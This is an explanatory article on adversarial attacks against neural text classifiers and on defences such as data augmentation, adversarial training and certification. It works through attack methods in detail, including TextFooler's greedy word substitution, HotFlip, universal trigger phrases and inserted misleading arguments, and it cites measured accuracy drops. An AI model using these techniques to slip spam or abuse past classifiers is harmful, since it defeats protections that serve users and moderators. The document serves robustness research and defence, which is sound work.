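# Defending text classifiers with data augmentation and adversarial training, and testing certified regions with attack sets

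## How text classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, websites use them to find abusive comments, and companies use them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Most are now neural networks that learn the task from thousands of labelled examples. They are usually right on ordinary text, but a typo, a synonym or a rephrasing that would seem trivial to a reader can change the label. Spammers therefore have a reason to look for changes that get their messages through.

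One remedy researchers have tried is to train classifiers on altered text, either by adding altered copies to the training set beforehand (data augmentation) or by searching for the most harmful alterations during training (adversarial training). Another is to try to prove, with a program called a verifier, that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a specified set. Judging either remedy requires knowing how attacks work and what the published robustness figures measure.

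### From text to label

A neural text classifier must first convert text into numbers. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A table then maps each token to its embedding, a vector (list) of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. An encoder, the main body of the network, combines the token embeddings into one embedding for the sentence. A last layer turns that into a score for each label and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

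Attackers can exploit the first step, in which a classifier turns text into vectors. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that a classifier's dictionary contains only a tiny fraction of the possible strings of letters, so almost any misspelling falls outside it. Classifiers that work with whole words give every such string the same "unknown" vector. If "terrible" is the only word in a review that clearly shows the writer's opinion, changing it to "terrib1e" removes most of the evidence. BERT, a network that Google pretrained on a large body of text and that many classifiers build on, splits rare words into pieces instead, so a misspelling produces different pieces with different vectors. Classifiers that read single characters have no unknown words, but they are no safer. Ebrahimi, Rao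 and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, and the classifier's answer changed from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

### Why text differs from images

The study of such attacks began with images, where the mathematics is easier. A digital image is a list of numbers, and adding a tiny amount to each produces another image that looks the same to a person. The size of the change has a natural measure, such as the largest change to any one pixel. Attackers can use the gradient to choose how to change each number, because it gives the rate at which the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier is) rises as that number increases.

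With text, an attacker can compute the gradient only for the word embeddings. A step along the gradient raises the loss, but it ends at a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason image attacks can't be applied directly to text. Rounding the vector to the nearest word works poorly, because after a short step the nearest word is usually the original, and after a long step it may be unrelated to the original.

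There is also no agreed measure of a small change to a text. The number of edited letters is a poor guide to meaning, since "the film is now funny" and "the film is not funny" differ by a single letter. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes nearly the whole word but hardly affects the meaning, yet this swap turned a review from 99% positive to 100% negative in an example that Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reproduce in *TextAttack*. Distance between embeddings can also mislead. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found in *TextBugger* that some embedding tables put "better" among the nearest neighbours of "worst", because the two words appear in similar contexts. They also note that readers can see a change to a text, whereas a change to pixels can be invisible. Text attacks therefore rely on rules of thumb to preserve meaning, and researchers disagree about how often the true label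 stays the same.

### The parts of an attack

A perturbation is a change to a text or to the vector that represents it. An attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier give the wrong label without changing the true label. TextAttack, a software library by Morris and colleagues, describes every attack by four components.

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. Any wrong label counts as success in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label, such as "not spam". The transformation generates candidate changes, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word with a synonym. Constraints remove candidates that differ too much from the original text, for example those that change a word's part of speech or alter more than a set share of the words. The search method determines which of the remaining candidates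 to try and in what order.

Attacks need a search method because there are too many possible versions of a text to try them all. A review of 20 words with five acceptable substitutes for each has 6<sup>20</sup> versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. Half of the 16 published attacks reproduced in the TextAttack library at its release rank the words by importance, then change them greedily, one after another. Many of these attacks differ mainly in where their substitutes come from. The TextAttack code for PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, mostly combines ready-made components: an untargeted goal, a swap based on the dictionary WordNet, two simple constraints and a greedy search.

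### A greedy attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which is probably the best attack to learn from. Suppose a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a probability of 0.94 for "positive". (The review and its numbers are invented.) The attacker knows nothing about the network's internals but can send it texts and read the probabilities.

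The attack first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability falls:

importance of a word = P(positive, full text) − P(positive, text without the word)

Deleting "charming" lowers the probability to 0.71, so that word scores 0.23. "Clever" scores 0.14, "script" 0.04 and "film" 0.02. If deleting one word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score, which ranks it higher. It excludes "a" and "with" from the list because replacing function words tends to make a sentence ungrammatical.

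Next it takes the top word, "charming", and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours from a table of embeddings designed for finding synonyms. It discards words of another part of speech, such as the noun "charm". It then uses a separate encoder to turn the old and new sentences into vectors and compare them, and discards any candidate that makes the two sentences too different. The classifier then scores the remaining candidates.

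| Word to replace | Candidate | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| charming | delightful | 0.95 |
| charming | lovely | 0.93 |
| charming | quaint | 0.62 |
| clever, with "quaint" already in place | smart | 0.58 |
| clever, with "quaint" already in place | ingenious | 0.55 |
| clever, with "quaint" already in place | cunning | 0.44 |
| clever, with "quaint" already in place | crafty | 0.38 |

No substitute for "charming" flips the label, so the attack keeps "quaint", which lowers the probability of the positive label most, and moves on to "clever". Two substitutes for "clever" bring that probability below one half. When candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original instead of the one that lowers the probability most. Suppose that is "cunning". The attack stops with "A quaint film with a cunning script", which the classifier labels negative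 but most readers would probably still take as praise, though fainter. The attack used 15 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and seven for the candidates.

A greedy search never revisits its earlier changes. It can miss two word changes that do no harm separately but flip the label together, and it fails if it runs out of words to change. Beam search reduces the risk by developing several partly altered texts at once. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, combines pairs of them and retains the more harmful results. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used one against a BERT classifier of movie reviews and cut its accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. A2T, an older attack that they ran for comparison, left accuracy at 59.8%. But their search changed 21% of the words,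 against 12% for A2T, and needed about 133 queries per review, against 18, so some of the gain comes from changing more words and making more queries.

### Characters, words, sentences and inserted phrases

Surveys such as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sort attacks first by the size of the unit they change. DeepWordBug, a character-level attack by Gao and colleagues, finds the important words and swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts a letter in each. TextBugger tries five changes on a word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character such as "0" for "o", and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It keeps whichever change lowers the true label's probability most, so it can act at either the character or the word level. A spell-checker in front of the classifier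 undoes many character-level changes, which is one reason so much of the research concerns whole words.

Word-level attacks mostly follow the worked example but differ in how they rank words and where they get synonyms. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) picks the most harmful WordNet synonym for every word before it ranks the words. It then scores each word by multiplying the drop in probability that the chosen synonym causes by a weight that grows with the word's saliency, which is the drop when "unknown" replaces the word. An important word with no damaging synonym therefore ranks lower, whereas TextFooler would query replacements for it first.

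*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its substitutes from BERT, which was trained to predict words from their context, so they fit both the sentence and the word they replace. Because "good" and "bad" can fit the same context, the attack has to filter out antonyms with a dictionary when it is used on reviews. Against a BERT classifier of long movie reviews, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, with 454 queries per review. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, with 1,134 queries per review.

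For a sentence-level attack, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to paraphrase a sentence in a given grammatical form, as described in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. It might turn "The film was dull, though the actors tried" into "Though the actors tried, the film was dull". Counting changed words is a poor way to measure this kind of edit.

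A trigger phrase is added to a text without changing the original words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single phrase that would work on any input. They placed "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews and used the gradient to repeatedly replace its words with ones that made "negative" more likely. The resulting phrase, "zoning tapping fiennes", lowered the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, wanted triggers that read more naturally and obtained phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. Putting "bad bad bad" in front lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 38%. But a review that opens with such words is arguably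 no longer positive, which is a good reason to exclude words that express sentiment, as Wallace and colleagues did.

Inserted text may now be a larger danger than reworded text. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a recent language model that returns a decision with a probability instead of text. They counted only decisions that Jev had made correctly before the attack, and only edits that other language models judged to leave the right answer unchanged. Paraphrases and synonyms flipped at most 9.1% of the decisions, while inserting a plausible but invalid argument for the wrong answer flipped 77.2%.

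### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. HotFlip is a white-box attack: it uses the network's gradients. Each character enters the network as a vector with a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else, so replacing *a* with *b* moves a 1 from one position to another. The estimated effect is

change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss at *b*) − (slope of the loss at *a*)

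One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position, whereas an attacker without gradients would have to test each replacement separately. The estimate is inexact because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one letter for another is a much larger change. HotFlip uses beam search to find several replacements that work well together. It fooled a character-level news classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9.

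A black-box attacker only sends inputs to the classifier and reads its outputs. DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack all need the output probabilities to rank words and choose the most harmful candidate, as the worked example shows. TextBugger has white-box and black-box versions.

Some attacks need only the label that the classifier outputs. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that replaces words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and finally runs a genetic algorithm to find a wrongly labelled text as close in meaning to the original as possible. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refines this method. Universal triggers need even less access to the model when used. Finding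 one requires gradients, but anyone can then paste it into a text, and Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers also worked on models they had not searched on.

More access to the model does not guarantee a stronger attack, because constraints on the changes can matter more. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to replace whole words and required each replacement to be a close synonym with the same part of speech, one or two changes fooled a movie-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

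### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those correctly labelled texts that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

Take 1,000 test texts, of which a classifier labels 900 correctly, and an attack that flips 630 of the 900. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 630/900 = 70%, and accuracy under attack is 270/1,000 = 27%. Any two of the figures give the third:

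accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The two robustness figures can rank classifiers differently because the attack's success rate counts only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. Suppose a second classifier labels 750 of the texts correctly and the attack flips 495 of them. The attack's success rate is lower, at 66%, which looks better for the defender, but only 255 texts are still labeled correctly, so accuracy under attack is 25.5%.

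Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, define the success rate in this way. PWWS reduced the accuracy of one movie-review classifier from 88.8% to 26.3%, a success rate of 70.4%, while random synonyms reduced it only to 80.6%. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Morris and colleagues found a similarly wide spread when they ran several attacks on a small movie-review classifier with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under the word version of HotFlip, 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler.

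Two tests that use the same attack may still not be comparable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) complain in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that published tests differ in how many synonyms, changed words and queries they allow. To compare defences, they set four limits: a minimum similarity between the original and altered text, at most 50 synonyms per word, a maximum share of changed words (30% for short news items, 10% for long movie reviews), and at most 50 queries for each word in the text. Such limits affect the results for BERT on AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics.

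| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler as Jin and colleagues ran it, changing 22% of words on average | 94.2% | 12.5% |
| TextFooler within the four limits | 94.5% | 19.1% |
| Genetic search of Singh and colleagues, changing 12% of words on average | 95.1% | 73.2% |

The three classifiers differ, but their clean accuracies are so close that most of the gap must come from the attacks and the changes they were allowed to make.

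Running a full attack on every new classifier is slow, so many tests instead use an attack set, a fixed collection of attacked sentences. This test is generally easier because the attacks were not adapted to the classifier being tested, but the difference can be small. Hu and colleagues attacked Jev and flipped 46.3% of its correct decisions overall. When they gave the same attacked texts unchanged to eight other models, between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions flipped.

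### Empirical results and certificates

All three measures are empirical. When a text survives, the classifier has correctly labeled every version the attack tried, perhaps a few hundred. The 20-word review above has about 3.7 million billion versions, and an untested one may well fool the classifier. A better search, or the same search with more queries, can lower the figure but can never prove that it is the lowest possible.

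A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every member of a stated set, including members that no one has tested. Verifiers obtain such proofs by calculating what the network can output over the whole set at once, usually a region of embeddings. For a given set of changes, the share of test texts that are both correctly classified and certified can never exceed the accuracy under any attack limited to those changes. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these two numbers, so both are good estimates of it when they are close together. A wide gap means that either the attack or the proof method is too weak, but it is impossible to determine which from the two numbers alone.

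The value of the proof then depends on the stated set. Li and colleagues object that almost all the certified defences they surveyed assume that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use, though real attackers need not keep to the defender's list. A proof that covers every listed synonym of "charming" holds against any search through that list, however long, but it does not cover a misspelling such as "charmin".

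## Data augmentation: training on altered copies of the text

A classifier trained only on clean text may not treat "charmin" as "charming". The easiest remedy is data augmentation, which adds misspellings, synonyms and rephrasings to the training set. Researchers adopted it mainly to enlarge small training sets, so much of the evidence for it concerns accuracy on ordinary text, and a method that improves that accuracy may not help against an attacker.

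### The procedure

The developer chooses a kind of perturbation, such as swapping two letters or replacing words with synonyms. A program then makes *b* altered copies of each training sentence and gives every copy the label of its original. From the positive review "A charming film with a clever script" it might produce "A charming flim with a clever script" and "A delightful film with a clever script", both labelled positive. The developer then trains the classifier as usual on the larger set.

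Ordinary training adjusts the network to make its average loss over the N training sentences small. With augmentation the average becomes

average loss = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> [ (1 − w) · loss(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) + w · (1/b) Σ<sub>k</sub> loss(x′<sub>ik</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) ]

where x<sub>i</sub> is a sentence, y<sub>i</sub> its label, x′<sub>ik</sub> its *k*-th altered copy, and w the weight on altered text. If the copies simply join the originals and every text counts equally, w is b/(b + 1). One copy per sentence then gives altered text half the weight, and four copies give it 80%. A developer can also set w directly, as Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did when they gave original and randomly altered sentences equal weight.

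This formula does not depend on the classifier's current mistakes, whereas adversarial training repeats its search for harmful changes as the classifier learns.

### Random edits and typing errors

The best-known recipe is easy data augmentation (EDA), which Wei and Zou (2019) built from four random edits. Each copy undergoes one kind of edit: replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, inserting a synonym of some word at a random position, swapping two words, or deleting each word with a small probability. For example, deletion turned "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life".

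Such copies make a classifier less likely to rely on one word or an exact word order. Across five datasets and two older kinds of network, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained networks such as BERT. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such edits often make large language models perform worse.

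Random edits can also make the label wrong. If the program picks each of the four edits equally often and deletes 10% of words, a copy of "the film is not funny" has a 2.5% chance of losing its "not" through deletion while keeping the label "negative". Wei and Zou checked for this by plotting the vectors that a trained classifier gave to original and altered sentences, and found that the altered ones lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence that the labels were still right, because a classifier that ignored "not" would also place sentences with and without it close together. *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) only inserts punctuation marks at random. It beat EDA on all five datasets, but it doesn't expose the classifier to new words or typos.

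Rules can imitate typing errors more directly. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, wrote rules that insert, delete, double or swap letters, replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, change capitals, or substitute a misspelling from Wikipedia's list. They used the rules to test classifiers, but a developer can also apply them to a training set. BERT's accuracy on movie reviews fell from 92.2% to between 75.5% and 78.3% under the random edits, and to 62.0% under the common misspellings. Random edits rarely produce errors like "definately", so using them alone would leave out many of the mistakes people make.

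Training on character noise may leave a classifier vulnerable to the same kinds of noise. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) fine-tuned Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several listed options, on 2,818 examples plus 761 extra copies containing typos, capitals, look-alike Cyrillic letters or invisible characters. Attacks of the same kinds had made a similar model lose 19% of its correct answers, and the extra training reduced such losses by only 5.8 percentage points. The damage from character attacks closely followed the increase in the number of tokens, so the difficulty probably lies in how the tokeniser splits altered words, and 761 examples cover very few of the possible splits. The data were synthetic and Khan and P trained each of these models only once, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

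### Synonyms, translation and paraphrase

Replacing words with synonyms is closer to what word-level attacks do. It trains a classifier to treat "film" and "movie" the same way, but it covers only word pairs in the developer's dictionary or embedding table, and it doesn't change the sentence structure.

Back-translation also changes sentence structure. A program translates a sentence into another language, such as German, and back into English, which usually produces a slightly different wording of the same idea. A developer can instead ask a large language model to rewrite the sentence without changing its meaning. Both methods produce fluent text, so the training data gains new phrasings but few misspellings and few of the slightly odd word choices, like "a cunning script", that attacks depend on.

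Fluent text also isn't always better training data. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets, some with far more examples of one label than of another. Six methods used a language model to write or rewrite text. None of them beat a much simpler method that picks a point between two examples with the same label in embedding space and adds another copy of the real training text nearest to it. On a dataset with 28 emotions, the simple method led by about 0.063 in macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) also compared methods on emotion labels and, according to Inoshita, found that back-translation and paraphrasing did at least as well as having a language model write new examples from scratch.

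These results are for clean accuracy. Copies of real texts contain no new wording, so they probably would not protect against attacks that reword the text. Paraphrases could still be the better defence, even where they do not improve clean accuracy.

### Edits that change the label

Counterfactual edits are meant to change the label. A person changes as little as possible to make "the acting was superb" negative, perhaps writing "the acting was wooden", and gives the new sentence the new label. Such pairs teach the classifier which words determine the label, while ordinary augmentation teaches it which words don't affect it. Polyjuice, a language model trained to make such edits, can insert a negation or change a quantity on request, which saves much of the writing, but a person still has to decide the label of each edited sentence.

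Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, used both kinds of pair to teach a question-answering model about negation. For one kind, they followed "The Broncos won" with a claim that some people say otherwise, and kept the answer. For the other, they changed the sentence to "The Broncos didn't win" and marked the question as having no answer. Even with triple weight on examples containing a negation, accuracy on attacked questions rose only half a percentage point over the starting model. That model had already trained on attacked questions and got 88.4% of them right, so there was limited room for improvement.

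Counterfactuals address a different weakness from the one synonym attacks exploit. A classifier can learn that "wooden" makes a review negative and still misclassify a review that contains "quaint".

### Retraining on stored attacks

The sources of altered text described so far don't depend on where a classifier is weak. To find its weaknesses, a developer can train the classifier and then run an attack that alters its training texts to fool it. The developer adds the altered texts that succeed to the training set, with their correct labels, and trains a new classifier on the expanded set. The attack runs only once, against the finished first classifier.

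Jin and colleagues tried this with TextFooler in 2019. They trained BERT from scratch on short movie reviews together with the stored attacks, then ran TextFooler again on the retrained model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) reported a larger gain from the same idea in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*. Their BERT classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 16.9% to 34.6% on the same collection of short reviews, and from 12.4% to 34.2% on long ones. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on the short reviews and 0.2 on the long ones, but the attack still defeated the classifier on most of the reviews.

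Bao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the training set staying fixed while the attack adapts. Suppose the invented sentence "A quaint film with a cunning script" is added to the training set with the label "positive". The classifier may learn to accept "quaint" and "cunning". TextFooler then queries the new classifier and, when those words no longer help, tries others from its list of 50 neighbours.

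The other obstacle is the computation required. TextFooler makes 1,134 queries per long movie review, so attacking a training set of 25,000 such reviews would take about 28 million queries. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) argues that this much computation keeps developers from storing enough attacks to make much difference.

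### Why sampling cannot cover the threat

A review with 20 replaceable words and five options for each, counting the original word, has 5<sup>20</sup> versions, about 95 trillion. A developer who makes 16 copies of the review, the largest number that Wei and Zou recommend, covers roughly one version in six trillion. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a median of 10<sup>31</sup> versions for long movie reviews under their own list of substitutions. Covering every version is manageable only for very short texts with very few edits. Huang and colleagues give the example of a six-word sentence, "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 versions if a typist hits a neighbouring key up to three times.

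Augmentation could still work even though it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible versions. Ordinary training also covers only a tiny fraction of all possible reviews, and the classifier handles most new ones well because they resemble those it has seen. Attacks are different because they pick out the rare versions that fool the classifier. If one version in a million does so, the 16 random copies have about a 0.0016% chance of including one, while the attacker has about 95 million to find.

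Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler with its word ranking switched off, so that it replaced the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on short movie reviews, against 11.5% under the full attack. Most random changes do little harm, so training on them gives the classifier little practice with the harmful ones.

Augmentation can still help considerably. On long movie reviews, Jia and colleagues measured 8% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 35% after augmentation. Hauser and colleagues did better by choosing which words to replace. For every batch of training texts, they used gradients to find the 40% of words that mattered most and replaced them with random neighbours from an embedding table, favouring less similar neighbours because attacks do too. They then trained on the original and altered batches together. TextFooler's success rate fell from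 85.0% to 52.4% on news items and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp reviews, while clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from about 14% to 45% on news and from about 9% to 68% on Yelp.

Those are large gains for a method that runs no attack. They probably come partly from making fresh copies for every batch, whereas a stored attack would give one fixed copy. They also come partly from knowledge of the attack's design, because Hauser and colleagues drew their replacements from the same kind of embedding table as TextFooler, with the same limit on similarity. The method is also partly adversarial training, since its gradients come from the classifier as it trains.

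An attacker with several attempts can undo much of the benefit. Khan and P also trained Laya on a mixture of character noise, irrelevant text and inserted sentences that named a wrong answer. They then tested it with 34 new attacks, most of which also inserted sentences. On average, a single attack produced the answer the attacker wanted on 5.3% of the texts. An attacker who could try all 34 on each text and keep whichever worked succeeded on 57.9%.

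### How much altered text to add

Training on a larger share of altered text exposes the classifier to more attacks but puts less weight on ordinary text. Arockiaraj and colleagues varied this share in experiments with trigger phrases. They generated phrases that make a movie-review classifier label negative reviews positive, put the phrases in front of a set share of the training reviews, fine-tuned the classifier, and then generated new phrases against it. Because each round generates new attacks, this method is closer to adversarial training than to augmentation with a stored set. The results below are from after 20 rounds, each with up to five passes through the data.

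| Share of training reviews given a trigger | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 82.0% | 21.0% |
| 60% | 82.9% | 23.1% |
| 80% | 84.1% | 15.7% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 17.1% |

These figures don't show that a larger share of attacked reviews helped, although Arockiaraj and colleagues thought it did. Accuracy swung widely from round to round, so the differences between the shares may be chance. In longer runs of 100 rounds, shares of 60% and 100% both ended at 32.9%. The best run, which left the original reviews out of fine-tuning, reached 48.8%, with clean accuracy of 83.9%. However, their measure counts only reviews with the label that the attack tries to flip, here the negative ones, so a classifier that had only become more likely to answer "negative" would score better even if it misclassified more positive reviews.

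Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh found a much sharper optimum in question answering, where the attack adds a distracting sentence to the passage. When 20% of the training examples were attacked, a small network of 14 million parameters improved from 54.0% to 66.6% on attacked questions but fell from 78.2% to 62.9% on ordinary ones. At 50%, it scored about 45% on both, worse than before. A network eight times larger, trained with 20% attacked examples, improved on both, to 88.4% and 90.0%. They conclude that a big enough network can improve on attacked questions without getting worse on ordinary ones.

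That conclusion needs some caution, because the larger network may have trained on some of its own test questions. The paper describes one version of the mix as containing 10,570 ordinary questions, exactly the size of the development set on which researchers normally test models for this dataset. The 1,779 original attacked examples are almost exactly half of the 3,560 in the attack's test set.

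Adding any text to a training set changes the result, so to measure the effect of augmentation on clean accuracy fairly, Khan and P trained a control model on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 unaltered duplicates. The duplicates alone raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The model trained on the full mixture of attacks scored 0.2 points below the model without extra examples and 1.9 points below the control. With only 566 test texts, the 95% interval for the difference from the control runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5, so the true loss could be zero or substantial.

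Augmentation also copies labeling errors. If an annotator has marked a scathing review as positive, making 16 altered copies turns one wrong example into 17. The percentage of wrong labels stays the same, but the network now trains on the same mistake in 17 slightly different wordings and may be more likely to learn it. Edits that accidentally change the meaning add more wrong labels. Developers also need to set their test sentences aside before making any copies. Otherwise, near-duplicates of the training sentences end up in the test set and inflate the classifier's score.

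## Adversarial training: training on the worst change found

Random copies and stored attacks both miss many of the changes that would fool the finished classifier. Adversarial training instead searches for harmful perturbations throughout training, trains the classifier on what it finds, and then searches again against the updated classifier. Some authors use the term more loosely. Goyal and colleagues, for example, count data augmentation as a form of adversarial training.

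### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the aim of a small average loss but replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause:

min<sub>θ</sub> average over (x, y) of [ max<sub>δ in S</sub> loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its true label, δ for a perturbation and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is an attack on the classifier, and the outer minimisation is its training. Mądry and colleagues let each pixel of an image change by at most a small amount ε. For text, S can be a set of changes to the embeddings, or x + δ can stand for any rewording that the developer's rules allow.

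The loss of a neural network has many peaks over S, and a search finds only some of them. If the search is weak, the classifier can do well in training while worse perturbations remain. If a developer could compute the inner maximum exactly, a value below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) would show that no allowed perturbation could fool a two-label classifier, because the true label would always keep a probability above one half. Certified training replaces the search with an upper bound on the loss, but this usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

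In practice, the program alternates between two steps. It searches for δ with the weights fixed, then keeps that δ and takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss at x + δ.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and then, if the move has left the allowed region, returns it to the nearest point inside:

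x(t+1) = proj<sub>S</sub>[ x(t) + step · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

In this formula, S is the region itself, centred on the original input. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.

Suppose an encoder gives a positive review the two-number embedding (0.5, 0.2), and the region extends 0.3 either side of it in each dimension. The first number can then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the second from −0.1 to 0.5. The classifier computes a score z = 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and gives "positive" a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

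PGD usually starts from a random point in the region, say (0.6, 0.4). There z is 0.8, the probability of "positive" is 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. The gradient of the loss is (−0.62, 0.31), so the loss rises when the first number falls or the second rises. PGD keeps only the signs, (−1, +1), and with a step of 0.2 it moves to

(0.6, 0.4) + 0.2 · (−1, +1) = (0.4, 0.6)

The second number now exceeds its limit of 0.5, so the projection moves it back to 0.5. The step ends at (0.4, 0.5), where the probability is 0.57 and the loss is 0.55. One more step leads to the corner (0.2, 0.5), where the probability is 0.475 and the classifier outputs "negative".

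Because this toy classifier is linear, that corner is the worst point in the region. In a neural network the gradient varies across the region, so PGD takes several small steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step. For a ball-shaped region, PGD divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. The region can also be a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases, as in some verification studies.

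To check how often PGD misses a much worse point, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many places but at very similar losses, which suggests that much worse points are rare, or at least hard to find with gradients. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. Those 2017 results made PGD the usual choice for images, but they do not show that it is a good model of an attacker who rewrites sentences.

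### Perturbing word vectors

Researchers had applied the idea to text a year earlier. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Their method joins the embeddings of all the words in a review into one long vector and computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to it. It then adds the perturbation

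r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, so r always has length ε. This is a single step, with no further search. The network trains on the sum of the loss on the original vector and the loss on the perturbed one. Miyato and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average size. Otherwise the network could have made the perturbation harmless simply by making the embeddings larger.

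They also used a variant, virtual adversarial training, that needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's output probabilities, rather than the one that most raises the loss. It measures this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence is at its minimum at the original text, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The method therefore adds a tiny random vector before computing the gradient. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, report that computing the gradient used in training takes no more than two forward and backward passes through the network.

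The variant needs no labels, so it can also train on unlabelled text. With 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled movie reviews, it reduced the LSTM's error rate on ordinary reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, which equalled the best published result in 2016. Random perturbations of the word vectors helped less than adversarial ones in every comparison. An average review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. By a rough calculation, a random step typically changes the loss about 0.4% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

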